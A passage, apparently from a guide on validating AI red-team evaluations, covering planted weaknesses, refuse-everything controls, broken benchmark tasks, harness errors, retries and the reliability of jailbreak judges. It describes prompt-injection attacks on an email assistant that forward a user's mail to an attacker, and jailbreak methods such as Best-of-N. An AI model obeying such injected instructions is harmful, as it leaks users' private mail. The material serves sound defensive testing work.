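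For an attack suite, the developer can avoid this by proving that each planted weakness is real. Before running the suite, someone finds an attack that works on the damaged copy and fails on the original. The attack shouldn't come from the suite, because that would make the test circular. Any weakness that passes this check stays in the denominator.

The developer also needs to decide what counts as detection. *AgentAssay* would count a mutant as detected if it merely takes more steps than the original. This helps to spot changes in behaviour, but it doesn't show that a release gate would stop a dangerous version. A stricter mutation score would count only the faults that make the gate hold or reject the version.

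A suite can expose a weakness much more often than its gate fails the version. Suppose a suite has ten cases in each of ten categories, and the gate requires a 97% pass rate. The developer plants a weakness that gives each attack in one category a 20% chance of success, while the version resists all attacks in the other categories. At least one attack succeeds 89% of the time, so anyone who reads the individual results will probably notice. But the gate fails the version only if at least four of the ten attacks succeed, which happens 12% of the time.

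Planted faults should therefore vary in severity. Almost any suite will detect a problem if the developer removes every safeguard from the email assistant. To find how small a weakness the suite can detect, the developer can disable the filter for hidden instructions on a random 20% of messages, then on 5%. A suite with one case per category would usually miss the 5% version, even though it covers every category.

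Most of *AgentAssay*'s operators imitate ordinary maintenance mistakes, such as losing an instruction or changing the model. An attack suite also needs faults that imitate security failures, such as obeying text in attachments or sending mail without the user's approval.

Bhardwaj's formula gives a suite with mutation score τ a chance of at least τ × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀)) of detecting a real regression, where δ is the size of the regression and δ₀ is the typical effect of one planted change. For a score of 80% and a regression of size δ₀, the minimum is 51%. The formula assumes that tests that catch simple faults also catch complex ones. Bhardwaj notes that there is good evidence for this in ordinary code, but that nobody has tested it at scale for agents.

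### A weakened target and one that refuses everything

Even without time for a full set of planted faults, a developer can usefully run an attack suite and a task suite on each of two control targets. One is a deliberately weakened copy of the system that still does its normal work. The other refuses every request.

| Target | Attack suite | Task suite |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately weakened copy | Should fail | Should pass |
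| Copy that refuses everything | Passes every case | Should fail |

If the weakened copy of the assistant passes the attack suite, the suite can't detect that weakness. If the copy also fails the task suite, the developer has probably broken something else, and the attack results may be misleading. For example, a copy that can no longer open mail will resist every attack in the inbox because it never reads them.

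The copy that refuses everything would pass a gate with only an attack suite, so this control shows whether the task suite would stop it. If the refusing copy passes many of the tasks, those tasks don't require the assistant to do enough. These controls test the suites as a whole, whereas known-answer controls test only the grader.

A real version is more likely to refuse some legitimate requests than to refuse everything, so the task suite should include ones that resemble attacks. An example is a user asking the assistant to forward an invoice to an accountant. A version that refuses whenever the word "forward" appears might resist every attempt to steal mail and still pass a task suite made up only of summary requests.

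### Defective cases in a complete suite

A suite can also cover everything on the list and still contain many broken cases. In the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, coding agents add features to real software, and hidden tests check the result. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken.

OpenAI first used an automated filter, which flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then examined these tasks in their software environments, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. The agent-assisted review classified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers 249 (34.1%). They found four main problems:

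- Tests that require a particular implementation the instructions never mention, and so reject correct work.
- Instructions that leave out requirements the hidden tests enforce.
- Tests that check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Instructions that point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

The engineers chose inadequate tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent-assisted review did so in only 4.1%. Inadequate tests are the most worrying defect for a release gate because they let solutions pass that should fail. The true figure could be higher, since neither review looked at tasks the filter had missed.

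The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, a model passes 587 of the 731 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the lower count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56. Some of those solutions may still have been correct, since a model can guess a missing requirement or remember the original code, but the score doesn't show how many. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation that developers use the benchmark.

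In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of audit with a tool called BenchGuard. It gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings, and prompts it to find contradictions between them. Nine subject experts had helped review the 102 data-analysis tasks in ScienceAgentBench before publication, but Tu, Wang and colleagues still found 12 defects, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them.

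In one task, the instructions named a file of heart recordings sampled at 1,000 Hz, but the reference solution opened a different file sampled at 100 Hz. Another task asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading script looked for names such as "Foscarnet". An agent that followed the instructions would have failed either task. Such mistakes are easy to miss because each part looks reasonable on its own and the task's writers already knew what they meant.

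Tu and colleagues also compared BenchGuard with an independent expert review of 50 bioinformatics tasks. The experts made 24 separate corrections, and five language models together identified 20 of them exactly, for less than $15. This is good evidence that the audit finds the kinds of defects experts find. It is weaker evidence about how many of BenchGuard's other warnings are correct, because the experts may have missed some defects. Tu and colleagues still want a person to check each warning.

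BenchGuard is for tasks with a defined output and a repeatable check. Tu and colleagues exclude open-ended conversations and agents whose actions can't be undone, such as sending real email. A developer could still make the same comparison for the email assistant's attack suite in a test copy of the mail system. The comparison could reveal, for example, a case where the assistant is told to summarise the inbox but the harness has put the malicious message in the spam folder.

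## What harness errors do to a pass rate

The hypothetical developer planned 1,000 attack cases and got scores for 940. The reported pass rate of 98.1% excludes the other 60. Excluding them may be reasonable, depending on what went wrong in those cases and where they were in the suite.

### Which failures belong to the harness

| What happened | Example with the email assistant | What the developer knows |
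|---|---|---|
| Rate limit or connection error | The model's provider turns the request away because the harness has sent too many | Usually nothing, because the target never answered |
| Timeout | The assistant is still working when its time runs out | What the assistant did up to then |
| Killed container | The assistant's test environment uses too much memory and the system shuts it down | What the assistant did up to then |
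| Judge failure | The judge model returns something other than a verdict | Everything the assistant did, but not whether it passed |
| Case never graded | The run ends in a way that doesn't start the judge | Everything the assistant did, if the harness saved it |

Judge failures and ungraded runs are the easiest to repair, because the target has already responded and somebody only has to judge the saved record.

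Failures before the target starts are easy to attribute. *TerminalWorld* lists three kinds: terminal sessions that don't open, containers that take too long to start, and agents that the harness can't install. Failures partway through a run are harder to attribute. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which has agents make programs run faster, counts exceeding the memory or time limit as the agent's failure, but other developers class a container killed for using too much memory as an infrastructure error.

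Crashes tend to raise the pass rate in an attack suite, so a one-sided rule is better there. If the assistant forwarded the mail before the crash, the attack still counts as successful. If it hadn't, the case is unscored, unless the released product has the same limit. *When Agents Fail* (2026) makes the related point that a task run can end abnormally and still earn credit for work already done.

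Timeouts also depend heavily on how fast the setup is. In *Benchmarks as Software*, more than half of the failed trials on the repaired version of Terminal-Bench ended in a timeout, and the share ranged from 18% under one harness to 68% under another. At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower with one harness than with another, but most of that gap closed when the limit was extended by up to 32 times. Likewise, an assistant that runs out of time in a test might finish carrying out a malicious instruction in a real inbox, where there is no ten-minute limit.

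A busy provider can also make a target look slow. According to UK AISI's *Options*, the Inspect harness retries failed model requests without limit by default. A rate limit may therefore never appear as an error, but the time spent waiting counts towards any limit on total running time. Inspect has a separate limit on working time for this reason.

### Three ways to score 60 missing cases

| Treatment of the 60 cases | Calculation | Pass rate | Result at a 97% threshold |
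|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 922 ÷ 940 | 98.1% | Pass |
| Count them as resisted | (922 + 60) ÷ 1,000 | 98.2% | Pass |
| Count them as failures | 922 ÷ 1,000 | 92.2% | Fail |

Counting them as resisted and counting them as failures give the two extremes. Let *P* be the number of attacks resisted, *U* the number of unknown results and *N* the number of planned cases. If the target would have resisted *k* of the unknown attacks, the pass rate for the whole plan would have been (*P* + *k*) ÷ *N*. Since *k* can't be lower than 0 or higher than *U*,

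P ÷ N ≤ pass rate on all planned cases ≤ (P + U) ÷ N.

The bounds differ by *U* ÷ *N*, the harness error rate, which is 6% here. The 97% threshold lies between them, so the scored cases alone can't determine the result. To reach 970 passes, the target would have to resist at least 48 of the 60 missing attacks. The gate's decision to pass the target is wrong only if 13 or more of those attacks would have worked, which is a success rate above 20%, compared with 1.9% among the scored cases.

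If the crashes were unrelated to the attacks, excluding the crashed cases would be harmless, but a difference that large would be very unlikely. Statisticians call data lost for unrelated reasons "missing completely at random". *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) classifies slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals this way. That is plausible for rate limits if the harness runs the cases in random order. It is much less plausible for safety refusals in an attack suite, because refusals depend on what the prompt asks for.

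Judge failures may not be random either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) collected 8,400 scores from each of several judge models on the answers of an AI dental hygiene coach. One judge failed to return 137 scores (1.6%), mostly for correctness and completeness, and these failures clustered in longer prompts. Rerunning the missing items at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, reproduced the gaps. The missing scores affected 125 of the 1,200 answers, so an analysis that required every score for an answer would exclude 10% of the answers.

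Bounds need no assumption about why data is missing, but *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) notes that they can be wide when a lot of data is missing. In the example, the bounds are 6 points apart, while the 95% Wilson interval for the 940 scored cases is only 1.8 points wide. A suite ten times as large would shrink the interval to about a third of that width, but the bounds would stay 6 points apart if 6% of the cases still went unscored.

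If a target misses the threshold in the worst case, where every unscored run counts as unsuccessful, it makes more sense to trigger a rerun or a manual review than to treat the result as proof that the target is weak. With a 97% threshold, even a perfect target fails once more than 3% of the cases are missing, so an outage at a cloud provider could block a sound release. Some developers might still prefer always to use the worst case, because it gives the team a reason to fix the harness and prevents anyone from improving the score by letting difficult cases crash. *From Evidence to Action* uses it to compare harnesses.

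Developers should choose how to treat harness errors before they see the results, because all three treatments are easy to defend afterwards. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety benchmark for company agents, fixed its analysis plan in advance and included a second analysis that counts void runs as failures. All 2,784 of its runs produced scores, so the two analyses agreed. *TerminalWorld* reports its pass rate both with and without the errors in the denominator, and a release report can do the same in one extra line.

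### Forty errors in one category

Now suppose 40 of the 60 errors fell in one category, a set of 50 multi-turn attacks, each carried out over a long conversation.

| | Planned | Errors | Scored | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn attacks | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| All other attacks | 950 | 20 | 930 | 2.1% |
| Whole suite | 1,000 | 60 | 940 | 6.0% |

The overall error rate is still 6% and the pass rate 98.1%, but 80% of the multi-turn category is untested. If the target resisted all ten attacks that ran, the category's reported pass rate would be 100%, with bounds of 20% and 100%.

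A category can accumulate errors like these without having any fault of its own. Suppose each call to the model has a 2% chance of failing permanently. A case with one call then fails to finish 2% of the time, while a case with 80 calls fails to finish 1 − 0.98⁸⁰ = 80% of the time. The conversations that finish therefore tend to be short, so if the target gives in only after a long exchange, the ten scored cases are the least likely to show it.

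This makes the gate's decision look less safe. If 13 of the 40 missing multi-turn attacks succeeded, about one in three, the pass rate would fall below 97% even if the target resisted all the other missing attacks. A success rate above 20% seemed unlikely for 60 crashes scattered over the suite, but a target that refuses nearly every single-turn attack could plausibly give in to a third of multi-turn attacks. These results provide hardly any evidence either way.

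The developer can find the problem by calculating a separate error rate for each category and for tests with other features likely to cause crashes, such as long inputs or browser use. In this example, no acceptable limit on the overall error rate would have revealed the problem.

### How Inspect handles errors

A sample in Inspect is a single test case. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes a setting, fail_on_error, that controls how many samples can fail with an error before the whole evaluation fails.

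| Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| True (the default) | The evaluation fails at the first error |
| False | Errors never fail the evaluation |
| A proportion, such as 0.1 | The evaluation fails if more than 10% of samples have errors |
| A count, such as 5 | The evaluation fails if more than 5 samples have errors |

The default is strict. If each case has only a 0.1% chance of an error, a run of 1,000 cases finishes without one 37% of the time, so a team with a large suite will probably raise the limit. The example's 60 errors are within a 10% limit but exceed a 5% limit. A developer can set the limit for each task, so if the multi-turn attacks were a separate task with a 10% limit, that task would fail at the sixth error.

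Inspect doesn't score failed samples. It prints a warning and leaves them out of the metrics, which is the same treatment that gives the 98.1% figure. UK AISI gives an example with one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict from a judge model. The reported accuracy is 1 out of 2 because the last two are left out.

A developer can instead turn on score_on_error, which makes Inspect score whatever the target did before the error. If the third sample in that example had crashed while the agent was working, and the judge marked the unfinished work incorrect, the accuracy would be 1 out of 3. On an attack suite, this setting can raise the pass rate. If all 60 cases crashed before the assistant forwarded anything, a judge that searches for forwarded mail would pass every one, and the developer would report 98.2%.

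Inspect also records different kinds of missing scores in different places. It counts unreadable verdicts in unscored_samples but logs a crash only in the individual sample's record, so someone who reads only unscored_samples could miss every crashed container. Inspect doesn't treat an unreadable verdict as an error, so a limit set with fail_on_error wouldn't catch a judge that produced hundreds of them.

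Repeated runs can also hide missing scores. If a team runs a case twice and gets one pass and one unreadable verdict, Inspect's default averaging counts the case as a full pass, with nothing unscored. The original results remain in the log.

If the whole process stops unexpectedly, Inspect can recover the finished samples and rerun the ones in progress. Some agents hang every time, so a developer can instead record the unfinished samples as errors and close the run. The run then gets the status "success" if every other expected sample has finished. Another setting caps how many samples a developer can close this way, to guard against marking a run as complete after a provider outage.

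### When a blocked request counts as a defence

If a filter blocks an attack, it may have worked as intended or prevented the test from taking place, depending on whether it belongs to the system being tested.

| What the filter blocked | How to record the case |
|---|---|
| The attack, and the released product will have the same filter | Resisted |
| The attack, but only the test environment has the filter | Missing |
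| A request to the model that writes the attacks | Missing |
| A request to the judge | Missing |

PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for attacking AI systems, can count a response blocked by a filter as a refusal, according to Microsoft's *refusal scorer*. This is right when the filter is part of what the developer is releasing. In one test of a document-search app, Microsoft reported an attack success rate of 0% with gpt-4o-mini on its Azure service, compared with 12.5% for a small open model that ran without Azure's filter. Azure's content filter had caught many of the attacks, so the 0% is a fair score for the app on Azure, but not for gpt-4o-mini alone. Microsoft predicted that the model would have scored 0% without the filter too, but the test can't confirm this.

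When a safety classifier on one of Anthropic's recent models declines a request, the developer receives a normal response with a refusal code rather than an error, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Inspect passes this response on for scoring by default. On a task suite it typically scores zero, which UK AISI's *Fallbacks* calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". On an attack suite it would normally count as resisting the attack.

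Inspect's fail_on_refusal option turns these refusals into sample errors, and the error message gives the policy area if the provider supplies one. The option is useful for a task suite such as one on defensive hacking, where a classifier might block legitimate work and make a capable model look incapable. It is wrong for an attack suite if the classifier is part of the release, because it would discard the cases where the defence worked. A developer can also set the option for the target but not the judge.

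A provider may also let a different model answer after a refusal. If an evaluation of Claude Fable 5 allows this, Claude Opus 4.8 can answer the requests that Fable's classifier declined. The pass rate then covers both models together, which the developer wants only if the product also switches models after a refusal. The Inspect framework records which model produced each response, so the developer can separate the results by model.

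The most dangerous missing results come from content filters on the judge, because they can hide successful attacks. DataRobot's *safety_refusal*, the documentation for its safety test, warns that a filter may reject a request to the judge because the request contains a harmful prompt. DataRobot marks these cases as inconclusive rather than as failures. That is better than guessing, but the filter may be more likely to block the request when the target has complied, since the request then also contains the harmful answer. Suppose 10 of 100 attacks succeed and the filter blocks the judge on half of the successes. The developer sees 5 successes among 95 scored cases, an attack success rate of 5.3% instead of 10%.

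### What retries do to a score

Rerunning a case with a missing score works well when the cause was a random network fault. But if the chance of a fault depends on the result, retries can clear the errors and still leave the pass rate biased.

In the example with the filtered judge, the developer might set Inspect to retry samples with errors. If the rejected request causes a scoring error, Inspect can rerun the whole sample, including the target's response. The target then gets another chance to resist, and keeps getting one until the judge's filter lets its response through or the retries run out. If every attack has an independent 10% chance of success on each run, the final rate with enough retries is

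(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3%.

This is the same wrong answer the developer got by excluding the errors, but the error rate is now close to zero, so nothing looks wrong. If the same ten attacks worked every time and the filter blocked at random, retries would give the correct 10%. The developer usually doesn't know which situation applies, but can avoid the problem by sending the saved response to another judge or to a person.

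UK AISI gives a similar warning about bugs that only certain inputs trigger, since retries give those inputs more chances to succeed. It recommends checking whether retried samples have different results from the rest. A difference could mean either that the retries biased the results or that the retried cases are harder, so the developer would need to examine those cases to find out.

Retries can also change how many attempts an attacker gets. When a model refuses, one of the agent programs supplied with Inspect stops by default, and another tries up to three more times. If a classifier blocks a given attack 90% of the time, independently on each try, the attack gets past it in 10% of runs with the first program and 34% with the second. A developer who switched programs between versions would be comparing results from one attempt with results from up to four.

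Some actions aren't safe to repeat. *From Evidence to Action* limits retries after temporary connection errors and rules out automatically repeating a consequential action. In the email example, the connection might fail just after the assistant forwards the mail. A retry in the same mailbox would then start from a state the attack had already changed, so the harness should first restore a clean copy of the mailbox and keep the record of what happened.

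*Accelerate Bench* is an example of how to report retries in full. Eight agents attempted 32 tasks three times each, which required 768 scored runs. All 768 were obtained, but another 349 runs ended without a usable score, including 215 that failed because of the model provider's interface and 108 that the infrastructure cancelled. *Accelerate Bench* selected which runs to keep by completion time and status, never by score. This prevents anyone from picking the best result, but it can't rule out bias if a run's status depends on what the agent did.

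The final scored fraction in that study was 100%, so it doesn't reflect the 349 other runs. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) records each rerun beside the original it replaces and lists reruns separately for each configuration, so readers can check whether one agent needed far more reruns than another.

### When more memory makes the test easier

Removing the cause of an error can change what the suite measures. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic's setup guaranteed each task the memory and processing power that the benchmark recommends, but also capped it at that amount, so a brief spike in memory could kill the container. As many as 6% of tasks failed for infrastructure reasons, mostly unrelated to whether the model could solve them.

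Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the specified amount | 5.8% | Starting point |
| Up to three times the amount | 2.1% | No clear change (*p* = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | About 6 points higher (*p* < 0.01) |

Raising the resource limit to as much as three times the specified amount cut the errors by almost two-thirds, but the success rate changed no more than chance could explain. Most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway, because the agent wasn't close to a solution when it hit the limit. Excluding those crashes would have made the agent look better than it was.

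Above three times, however, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only another 1.6. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the gain. The rest must have come from runs that had previously failed without an infrastructure error, or from chance. Anthropic's explanation is that the extra resources let the agent use heavier methods, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

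One task asks the agent to fit a statistical model. Some agents begin by installing standard data-science packages, which under a tight memory limit exhausts the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. The limit determines which approach works, so the task partly tests how sparingly an agent uses memory.

The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, which has agents fix faults in real software, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. The two should be close enough that scores at either amount differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the specification met this condition.

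The right resource limit depends on what the suite is for. A developer who wants to know whether a coding agent will work in a customer's small container should test it in one. If the suite tests whether a model can build a dangerous exploit, the limit should be generous, since an attacker can rent a bigger machine. A tight limit in that test would make the model look less dangerous and could lead the developer to release a model that should be held back.

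### An agent graded half the time

Anthropic's killed containers at least showed up as errors. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues warned that the programs that connect models to benchmarks can fail silently and make an agent look worse than it is. They presented a shared harness, HAL, that was meant to eliminate common implementation bugs. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026), Yangze Liu found that HAL also had this problem of silent failures.

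HAL ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks, once with a program written for the benchmark (Tool-Calling) and once with a general-purpose one (Generalist). On the 41 tasks involving the airline's database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower. A general-purpose agent seemed to be worse at this job.

The benchmark grades a conversation only after the agent uses a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human, or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often finished its work, sent one last message and exited. The simulated customer usually didn't reply with the stop signal, so the grader never ran and the harness recorded a score of zero. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

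Liu replayed the agents' saved actions and graded the missing episodes under the benchmark's own rules. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and Tool-Calling's barely changed, so the two agents tied. If the 51% grading rate also holds for these 41 tasks, excluding the ungraded episodes instead would have put the Generalist's accuracy at about 0.30 ÷ 0.51 = 0.59, well above the corrected 0.43.

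Most of the increase came from tasks that required no change to the database, which the benchmark passes whenever the agent leaves the database alone, so it doesn't mean that the Generalist solved all of the newly passed tasks. On tasks that did require a change, accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. That gain is more credible, because the agent itself had made the required change in all 23 of the newly passed episodes. The 0.43 is a fair figure for comparing the two programs, since both now face the same rules, but it overstates the share of customers who got proper help.

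HAL's maintainers reproduced the error within five weeks and marked the Generalist's results as a lower bound. The stored scores are unchanged.

### Errors that the harness doesn't report

Developers can choose how to score an error only if the harness reports it. Otherwise, the software has already scored it. On HAL, the software counted such errors as failures, which lowered the agent's score, but security tools can just as easily count them in the tested system's favor.

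A user of Microsoft's automated attack tool asked whether a report was valid despite errors in the log, and Parashar (2025), in *Validity of Scan Reports Despite Logged Errors*, answered that it wasn't. Every risk category had run into "not found" errors, so no prompts had reached the target, yet the report gave an attack success rate of zero in every test. A release gate that checked only that rate would have passed a system that the tool had not tested.

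The software kit described in Strands Agents' *Reading the report* gives each attack one of three states: breached, defended or errored. It also has a simpler "passed" field, which is always true for an errored attack. The documentation tells users to check the state instead, but a script that relies on the "passed" field will count every errored attack as defended.

Other tools handle this better. The vulnerability scanner garak shows 0 out of 0 and a blank score when the target returned nothing it could evaluate. DefectDojo, which collects security findings, gives infrastructure errors a separate outcome when it imports PyRIT's results, on the grounds that such errors establish nothing about the target.

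A harness can't classify an error separately if it doesn't detect it. In the tests for *Mingbird* (2026), a harness for small open models, a competing agent lost its connection to the model in eight runs, and its software recorded all eight as completed. All eight runs used the smaller models in the study, so the errors also distorted the comparison between model sizes.

Even when a harness detects errors, the published results seldom include them. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Ziyuan Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models. None reported failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. The paper counts one repository as two entries because its parts behaved differently. Of the resulting 51 entries, 31 dropped failures without a visible count, 11 absorbed them into the score, and 9 logged them elsewhere. The paper proposes that every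 published score come with a list of what it leaves out.

Yangze Liu makes a smaller request, which is to report the fraction of episodes that the grader scored. With "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" on the leaderboard, readers would have seen that almost half the episodes had no score. The figure takes almost no work to produce, and in an attack suite it would reveal when the target was offline or the judge never ran.

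The scored fraction has to be calculated from evidence that the judge gave a verdict. Every ungraded episode on HAL had a stored score of zero, so counting stored scores would have given a scored fraction of 100%. Liu had to look for traces that the grader had left in the agents' records, and an early version of the count missed 73 episodes because it searched only the ends of the records. A harness can make this search unnecessary by logging three events for each attack case: the attack reached the target, the target responded, and the judge returned a verdict. A case without all three is unscored, unless the record already shows that the attack worked.

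Even a scored fraction of 100% doesn't guarantee that the verdicts are right, as Chen's audit showed.

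## Whether the automated judge labels attacks correctly

After a case finishes, a judge must decide whether the attack worked. This is easy if success leaves a definite trace. For the email assistant, a few lines of code can check whether the outbox contains a message to the attacker's address. But many attacks are meant to get the target to write something harmful, such as malware, and the judge must decide whether the reply really provides it.

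A rule-based judge searches the reply for words or patterns. One common rule counts the attack as resisted if the reply contains a phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I can't help with that", and as successful if it doesn't. Suppose the target replies, "Writing this would put people at risk, so let's look at how to report a phishing email instead." This refusal contains none of the listed phrases, so the rule counts the attack as successful. The opposite mistake is more dangerous for a release gate. If the target says "I can't help with that" and then writes the requested malware, the rule counts the attack as resisted.

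A model-based judge is either a classifier trained to label responses or a general chat model with written instructions. Strands Agents uses a chat model in its kit because a free-form attack has no single string to search for. The model reads the whole conversation and rates the attack's success from 0 to 1. Such a judge can recognise a refusal in unfamiliar words, but irrelevant features of a response can mislead it. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that harmless changes, such as a different output style, could add as much as 24 percentage points to the share of harmful responses a judge missed.

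### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Three figures describe a judge's errors:

- Sensitivity is another name for the true positive rate, the share of successful attacks that the judge catches.
- Specificity is the share of failed attacks that the judge labels failed, or 1 minus the false positive rate.
- Precision is the share of attacks labelled successful that really did succeed.

Precision depends on both the judge and how often attacks succeed. The table shows 1,000 attacks scored by a judge with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

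| Attacks that really succeed | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 80 | 18 | 82% |
| 20 | 16 | about 20 | 45% |

Researchers often validate judges on collections in which about half the attacks worked. A judge with 98% precision on such a collection can have a precision below 50% at a release gate, where perhaps one attack in fifty works.

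*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 responses from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Gao's figures imply that the annotators counted 270 of the attacks as successful, an attack success rate (ASR) of 45.3%. The specificities and ASRs in the table are also derived from the published figures.

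| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | ASR according to this judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's own classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 84.0% | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 87.4% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 99.1% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 99.4% | 3.0% |

The responses are identical in every row, but a release threshold that allows an ASR of up to 5% would pass the model with the last judge and fail it with the other three. Of the responses Qwen2.5-3B flags, 89% are successful attacks, but it misses 94% of all successful attacks. The three chat models are small and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so larger models with better instructions may do much better, but a developer can't infer that from a high precision figure.

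### Two judges for the same 23,000 responses

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied how changing the judge affects the results of garak, a widely used vulnerability scanner. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini. Each scan used up to 100 prompts per category, and they repeated it three times, producing about 23,000 responses. Most of garak's built-in judges (82%) are rule-based. They compared the default judges with Grok 4.1, which they gave general instructions for recognising a successful attack.

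The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% to 97%.

Because disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the same responses without seeing the other verdicts. They did this for the 22 categories where disagreement exceeded 5%. Measured against GPT-5.2's labels, garak's default judges were 72% accurate on average and Grok was 89% accurate, but accuracy varied widely around these averages.

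| Attack category | Default judge | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting false claims ("Misleading") | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Writing malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Repeating training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| TAP, an automated jailbreak method | 82.1% | 74.6% |

The rule with 2% accuracy did far worse than guessing, so it probably has a systematic fault, such as treating the wrong kind of reply as a success. Rules did better than Grok in four of the 22 categories, including the last two in the table.

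These accuracies measure agreement with GPT-5.2, another language model, which could make the same mistakes as Grok. The first author labelled 200 of the responses by hand, and GPT-5.2 agreed with 93% of those labels (a kappa of 0.85), with ten false alarms and four misses. If GPT-5.2 is wrong 7% of the time overall, Grok's real accuracy could be between about 82% and 96%, and that of the default judges between about 65% and 79%. The bottom of Grok's range is slightly above the top of the default judges' range, but the 7% is uncertain because it comes from only 200 responses.

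The human check provides much less evidence about individual categories, because its 200 responses are spread over 25 categories, an average of eight each. Three of the four misses concerned controversial topics. Both judges score badly in that category, perhaps partly because the reference labels are bad.

Erez and colleagues also report that ASRs can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. That is a limit, not a change they observed. For each category, they take the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagree and draw a band of that size on each side of the ASR. If the two disagree on 33 responses out of 100 and Grok gives the harsher verdict every time, the ASR does move by 33 points. If they split 17 to 16, it moves by one. (By the same method, Grok's 59.5% accuracy on controversial topics would give a band of about 40 points.)

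### Judges facing new attacks, models and subjects

Developers usually rely on someone else's validation of a judge, which may have used different kinds of responses from those in the developers' own tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges perform when the attack, the target model or the subject of the request changes. The study tried 100 harmful requests from HarmBench on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using five methods that ranged from simply asking to automated searches for a prompt that works.

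A judge called StrongREJECT screened all the responses, and people labelled only the ones it flagged as harmful. The team labelled 2,370 responses and recruited outside labellers for another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. The labellers rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and anything from 3 up counted as harmful. They rated only how fully the response complied, so malware that wouldn't run could still count as harmful.

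People found 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, which means that about 78% of StrongREJECT's alarms were false. (The paper attaches the 78% to the harmful responses, but that contradicts its own counts and its statement that higher ratings were rarer.)

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses. Half were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' accuracy was often close to that, and it varied with the combination of attack and model and with the subject of the request. On direct requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27B Gemma model.

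Moving the score cutoff between "harmful" and "harmless" didn't help much. When a judge called JailJudge scored Llama's responses, the chance that a harmful response scored higher than a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack. The two groups' scores overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them.

The same HarmBench classifier was right about 90% of Gao's responses. The way the "coin flip" study selected its responses probably explains much of the gap. StrongREJECT had already removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to label, and every harmless response left in the sample had been mislabelled as harmful by at least one judge. "Coin flip" therefore describes these judges fairly on suspicious responses but not on a whole test suite. The result still matters for a gate, because the suspicious responses determine the ASR. The study can't show how many successful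 attacks the judges missed, since nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT filtered out.

False alarms distort results most when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the five methods, tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any response. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms in 10,000 attempts, so a target that resisted every time would be recorded as broken.

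Schwinn and colleagues corrected each reported attack success rate (ASR) by multiplying it by the judge's precision. The ASRs of several methods fell considerably, and in one comparison Best-of-N went from the highest ASR to the lowest. The paper plots the results but doesn't state the size of each fall. At a precision of 22%, the average over all the labelled responses, a reported ASR of 90% would fall to about 20%.

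### Correcting for both kinds of error

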